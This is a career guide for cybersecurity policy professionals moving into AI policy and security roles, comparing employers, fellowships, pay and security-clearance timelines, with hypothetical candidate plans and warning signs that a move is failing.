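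The value of taking a job at an AI company depends on what the applicant would do differently from the next candidate, and whether the job gives them the authority to do it. People also point out that the company will fill the post whether or not they apply, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. If the next candidate would do the job equally well, the applicant adds little to either the company's speed or its safety.

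The case for working at an AI company seems good for jobs that protect model weights or check controls, and weaker for jobs that mainly build the company's influence in Washington. Applicants can ask at interview when the security or policy team last delayed a release, and what happened next. If nobody can think of an example, the job probably has less influence than applicants would expect from its title.

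### Think tanks and the UK AI Security Institute

Think tanks give staff more freedom to criticise both companies and agencies, but they usually pay much less than AI companies. They also differ from one another. RAND does a lot of research under federal contracts, some of it classified. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is much smaller and focuses on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank, which helps it reach Republican officials but may make it a poor fit for someone who wants to work mainly with Democrats.

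Whether a think-tank job needs technical security experience depends mostly on the research question. A researcher has to understand hardware to judge whether a limit on outgoing data would work, but needs knowledge of government to study which agency should help AI companies vet their staff. RAND's work on model weights needed both kinds of knowledge. In a project like that, someone with a policy background could do much of the interviewing and writing alongside a technical colleague.

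Think tanks influence policy indirectly, and a well-argued report may go unread. They have the most influence when officials face a deadline and have no draft to work from. The June order gave agencies 30 to 60 days for most of its tasks, so a think tank that already had a workable proposal could have helped them far more than one that started writing in June. NSPM-11 called for a reserve of AI experts outside government whom agencies can bring in when needed, so some people may be able to advise on classified problems without leaving their jobs.

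Outside the United States, the main option is the UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government's technology department that tests frontier models. It cannot block a release, so its influence depends on the quality of its research and on companies' willingness to give it access. Much of its work is technical, so policy people are more likely to fit into jobs that connect the research to ministers, other departments and foreign governments. A US clearance doesn't automatically transfer, and British vetting normally requires several years' residence in the UK, so the institute is a much easier option for UK officials than for US officials.

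The ratings below are judgements about typical mid-career and senior policy jobs, and individual jobs will differ.

| Employer | Influence | Independence | Pay | Speed of entry | Need for a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | High near the White House or at the NSA; at CISA, mostly over civilian agencies | Low in public, but officials can argue internally | Ordinary scale stops just under $200,000 | Often slow; CISA is hiring in large numbers | Common, and essential at the NSA |
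| Frontier AI company | High over one company, if the job has real authority | Low | $295,000 to $345,000 for the senior Anthropic job | Potentially quick for people who already qualify | Required for that job, less likely for compliance work |
| Auditor or evaluator | Uncertain until the accord's audits begin | Depends on the contract and on who approves publication | Varies widely | Possibly quick in early 2027 | Needed for some work on state attackers |
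| Think tank | Indirect, and greatest when officials need a draft | Fairly high, within funders' limits | Usually well below AI companies | Fairly quick for people with published work | Usually none, except for classified research |
| UK AI Security Institute | High within the UK, indirect elsewhere | Moderate, as part of a government | Usually well below US AI companies | Slow for most people from abroad | UK vetting is usual |

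## Making the move and noticing when it goes wrong

Some people have gone from cybersecurity policy to senior jobs in AI. The closest match is Michael Sellitto, who was director for cybersecurity policy on the NSC staff from 2015 to 2018 and led its international cybersecurity work. He then became the first employee and founding deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and now heads global affairs at Anthropic, according to *Michael Sellitto*, a profile from the think tank CNAS.

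Ben Buchanan started as a scholar of state hacking. He wrote two books on cybersecurity and international politics and directed the CyberAI Project at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology. He then worked in the White House for all four years of the Biden administration, in posts including National Security Council director for technology and national security and special adviser on AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

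Oumou Ly took a third route, which she describes in LSE's *Advising on our AI future*. Her cybersecurity job grew to include AI, whereas Sellitto and Buchanan each spent time at a university centre before their AI policy jobs. Ly worked on national security for the Senate Democratic leader, studied online influence operations at Harvard, and advised the head of CISA's Cybersecurity Division. She then joined a White House cybersecurity team whose work included the 2023 executive order on AI.

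Others have reached similar posts without specialising in cybersecurity. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, had been a Pentagon speechwriter, a think-tank scholar and the NSC's coordinator for technology, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Katrina Mulligan spent nearly 20 years at the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the NSC before becoming OpenAI's first head of national security policy and partnerships. In UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), she describes designing rules for how customers use the technology and negotiating terms with the Defense Department.

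All five worked in the White House or on the NSC staff at some point, so their seniority and contacts may have mattered more than their knowledge of cybersecurity. A mid-level CISA analyst probably won't get the same reception. The five careers show that the move is possible but not how likely it is to succeed, because profiles leave out people who tried and failed.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* cites Horizon's published figure that over 90% of its fellowship alumni have gone on to full-time policy and government jobs. But Horizon selected and trained these people, and the figure combines those from cybersecurity policy with engineers, doctors and historians, so a CISA official can't use it to estimate their own chances of success.

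### From finding the gaps to applying

An applicant can find their skill gaps by marking each duty in an advertisement for a job they want as done alone, done with an engineer's help, or never done. The table of skills in the model-weights example gives a first guess at where those gaps are. 80,000 Hours lists six especially valuable specialisms: national security, threat modelling, hardware security, cryptography, network security and red-teaming. Most policy people will have at most the first two. They don't need to master the others, but they should know enough to ask an engineer good questions. Management experience is also worth mentioning, because the field has far more junior people than senior ones.

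The next step is to learn how companies build and run AI models. A reasonable target is being able to diagram where a model's weights are from training to customer use, who can access them at each stage, and what work would stop if a rule removed that access. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course takes six days full time, or longer alongside a job. A PhD would take years, and 80,000 Hours advises against such long preparation for anyone who expects the key policy decisions soon.

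The applicant then needs a work sample. A good one would compare one company's published security commitments with RAND's measures for SL3. For each measure, the applicant copies the exact wording of any matching commitment and rates the measure as covered, partly covered or not mentioned. Suppose a company promises that only authorised staff can access its model weights. SL3 also requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, but the promise would still let one authorised employee copy the weights alone. The applicant would rate this measure "partly covered" and note what an auditor should ask to see, such as three months of approval logs.

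The most likely mistake is to assume that a company lacks any defence it doesn't mention. Companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret, so "not mentioned" means only that an outsider can't tell whether the defence exists. A security engineer should check the draft memo, and the company should get a week or two to correct errors. The finished memo could be four pages long and end with the one commitment the company should add first.

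Ly advises people not to wait for permission to write and speak, but many officials with clearances must submit their writing for government review before publishing it. They should ask about this requirement before starting.

Policy people can start applying while they are still learning. They will probably also need to have many informal conversations, and 80,000 Hours considers 20 to 30 normal for someone breaking into a new part of Washington. A fellowship is most useful to someone who lacks contacts or needs an income during the move. An official who already knows the hiring managers may do better applying directly.

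The applicant should set a review date, perhaps six months after the first application, and write down what would count as progress. Ten applications without an interview suggest the wrong jobs or a weak CV. Several interviews without an offer suggest a missing skill, and some interviewers will say which one if asked. After a year without an offer, it may be better to stay in cybersecurity policy and volunteer for any AI work in the applicant's current office.

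### Fellowships and US Tech Force

Most of the 2026 application rounds have closed. The best fit for a former cybersecurity official was Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which quickly places experienced people in executive-branch offices. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists cybersecurity policy work as relevant experience. The regular Horizon Fellowship is mainly for technology experts who are new to public service.

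Horizon also runs a virtual Career Accelerator, which accepts experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers people from neighbouring fields a supervised research project in Washington, but applications closed on July 12.

US Tech Force, a federal programme that brings technologists into agencies, is still hiring. It began recruiting specifically for cybersecurity in April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026). The programme is mostly for early-career technologists, so it is probably a poor match for someone without technical security experience. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* lists technical project management among the programme's fields, and that may be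 a policy person's best chance.

Joining can also be slow. In May, Tech Force had hired roughly 200 people but only 10 had started work. By mid-November about 500 had started, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The pay range below comes from MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* and dates from the programme's launch.

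| Programme | Pay | Terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon AI Rapid Response Fellowship | $170,000 to $200,000 or more; senior fellows from $250,000; benefits stipend on top | Full-time in the executive branch; US citizens only; clearance preferred | Closed July 22 |
| Horizon Fellowship 2027 | $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, $190,000 or more for senior fellows; $17,000 benefits stipend on top | Six months for junior fellows and 12 for others, with possible renewal; training from January, placements from about summer 2027 | Closed August 30 |
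| Horizon Career Accelerator | Financial support for a transition of 3 to 12 months | Virtual, September to May | Closed June 21 |
| US Tech Force | $150,000 to $200,000, as announced at launch | Two years in a federal agency | Open, with rolling hiring |

### How long a clearance takes

Applicants for a US security clearance need an employer to sponsor them. For staff of defence contractors, a first Top Secret clearance recently took an average of 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs. That was 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The NSA and other intelligence agencies often require a polygraph test as well, and Horizon warns that the whole process can then take a year or more.

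Many people can start work before the final vetting decision. Agencies can make a preliminary decision after basic checks, which took about 24 days for high-risk positions between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people being vetted don't have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work doesn't necessarily mean seeing classified information, so a new employee may spend months doing only unclassified work.

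Someone who already has a clearance is much better off. Moving it to a new employer took up to two days within the Department of War, the only department the council measured. All these figures are rough, because GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that 86% of the official timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate. The number of pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the quarter ending in June.

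About 250 prospective CISA hires were waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, which is discouraging for policy applicants.

### Three hypothetical candidates

All three candidates start in December 2026, and their current salaries are assumptions.

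**A CISA official** has 12 years in cybersecurity policy, a TS/SCI clearance and a salary of $150,000. They take leave in January for the six-day course and finish a work sample by the end of March. In April they apply for a senior policy job at an AI company and for one at the NSA's AI Security Center. They see their agency's ethics office before approaching the company, because US law restricts officials' work on matters that affect a prospective employer.

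If all goes well, they start at the company in July, after seven months. Their salary would roughly double at the pay Anthropic listed for its cyber lead. The NSA job would pay about what they earn now, and a polygraph could delay it until autumn or later. If Horizon ran another Rapid Response round on the same terms, their 12 years' experience might qualify them for the senior track, which would pay $250,000 or more. They should keep the CISA job until they have a firm start date, to protect their income and clearance.

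**A think-tank researcher without a clearance.** This researcher is a US citizen who earns $95,000 and already publishes as part of the job, so the work sample could come out in February. In March, they apply to think tanks that work on AI and to government offices with unclassified work, including CAISI and parts of Treasury and the Energy Department. A think-tank job might start in June at $95,000 to $120,000.

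If the new employer began sponsoring a Top Secret clearance on June 1, the clearance would arrive around January 30, 2028 after an average wait, nearly 14 months after the researcher began looking. The Horizon Fellowship would take longer. If its next round follows the same calendar, applications will close in August 2027 and most placements will start in summer 2028, about 19 months from now. The pay would be attractive, at $130,000 plus the $17,000 stipend, but the researcher should treat the fellowship as a backup.

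**A cyber diplomat who is not a US citizen** works at a European embassy in Washington, earns the equivalent of $90,000 and has no right to take an American job when the posting ends. That rules out the Rapid Response Fellowship, most federal jobs and the regular Horizon Fellowship, which Rutgers says requires eligibility to work in the United States.

The quickest move is probably within the diplomat's own government. They could ask in January for an AI post in the next rotation and start in September on the same pay. Their work sample might set out how two countries could notify each other when someone steals a dangerous model. If the ministry refuses, they could apply to think tanks, many of which hire non-citizens, and to AI companies' European offices. They could ask both about visas before the first interview. Quitting to search full time for six months would cost about $24,000 if they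 live on $4,000 a month. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving funds some career changes, so it would be worth applying for a grant before resigning.

### Early signs that a move is failing

Someone can get an AI policy job and still have little effect on AI. 80,000 Hours argues in *Many AI policy careers won't matter* that some jobs in the huge US policy system are much more promising than others. Much policy change happens in short periods when an issue has everyone's attention, and these periods are hard to predict, so the charity recommends building contacts, producing visible work and staying flexible. It also recommends general career capital over specialisation, but this seems to be advice for beginners, whose first policy jobs usually won't be about AI. A mid-career official already has general experience but lacks specialist knowledge of AI.

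A common mistake among policy people is advising on engineering they can't judge. The mistake is easy to miss in AI safety, where colleagues may also have little security experience. One early sign is that the adviser can repeat a recommended number, such as a limit on outgoing data, but can't say what would change it. Another is choosing between two engineers by which one sounds more confident. The adviser should bring in an engineer as co-author, with the final say on technical numbers, and concentrate on who must comply and how anyone would check that they do.

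An office can also lose its remit, as CAISI seemed at risk of doing in mid-2026. Its staff usually notice before any announcement, because other offices start sending them drafts of documents that the staff used to write. They can ask for a temporary assignment to the office that took over the work. It helps to have produced something any agency could use, such as a template for auditing a company's access controls.

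The warning sign with a clearance is a conditional offer with no start date, or no word from an investigator after about three months, roughly the average length of a Top Secret investigation. Candidates can do little to speed up the process except avoid errors that delay it. Cases are often rejected for missing fingerprints or an incomplete form, and each rejection adds an average of 12.5 days. Candidates should ask the employer for a preliminary decision and some unclassified work, and keep at least one application going for a job that needs no clearance.

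Party ties can keep candidates out of jobs they are otherwise qualified for. According to 80,000 Hours, for many roles even past donations can tie someone to one party. Political appointees usually leave when the White House changes hands, as Buchanan did. If interviews go well but the calls stop after someone asks about past employers or campaigns, politics may be the reason. The candidate could look instead at career civil-service posts, companies, state governments, or contractors such as RAND, where many people work while their party is out of power. Hiding the connection is a bad idea, since federal donation records are public.

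The last mistake is taking an "AI security" job that turns out to be ordinary cybersecurity with AI tools. 80,000 Hours warns that this is true of many jobs with the label. The work may be useful, but plenty of other people already do it. A candidate can check by asking in the interview which AI system the team protects, and from whom. If the answer is about using a chatbot to sort security alerts, the candidate will learn little in the job about governing advanced AI. Someone who has already accepted such a job could ask to take responsibility for the company's rules for its own AI agents, and start applying elsewhere if the company still refuses after six months.
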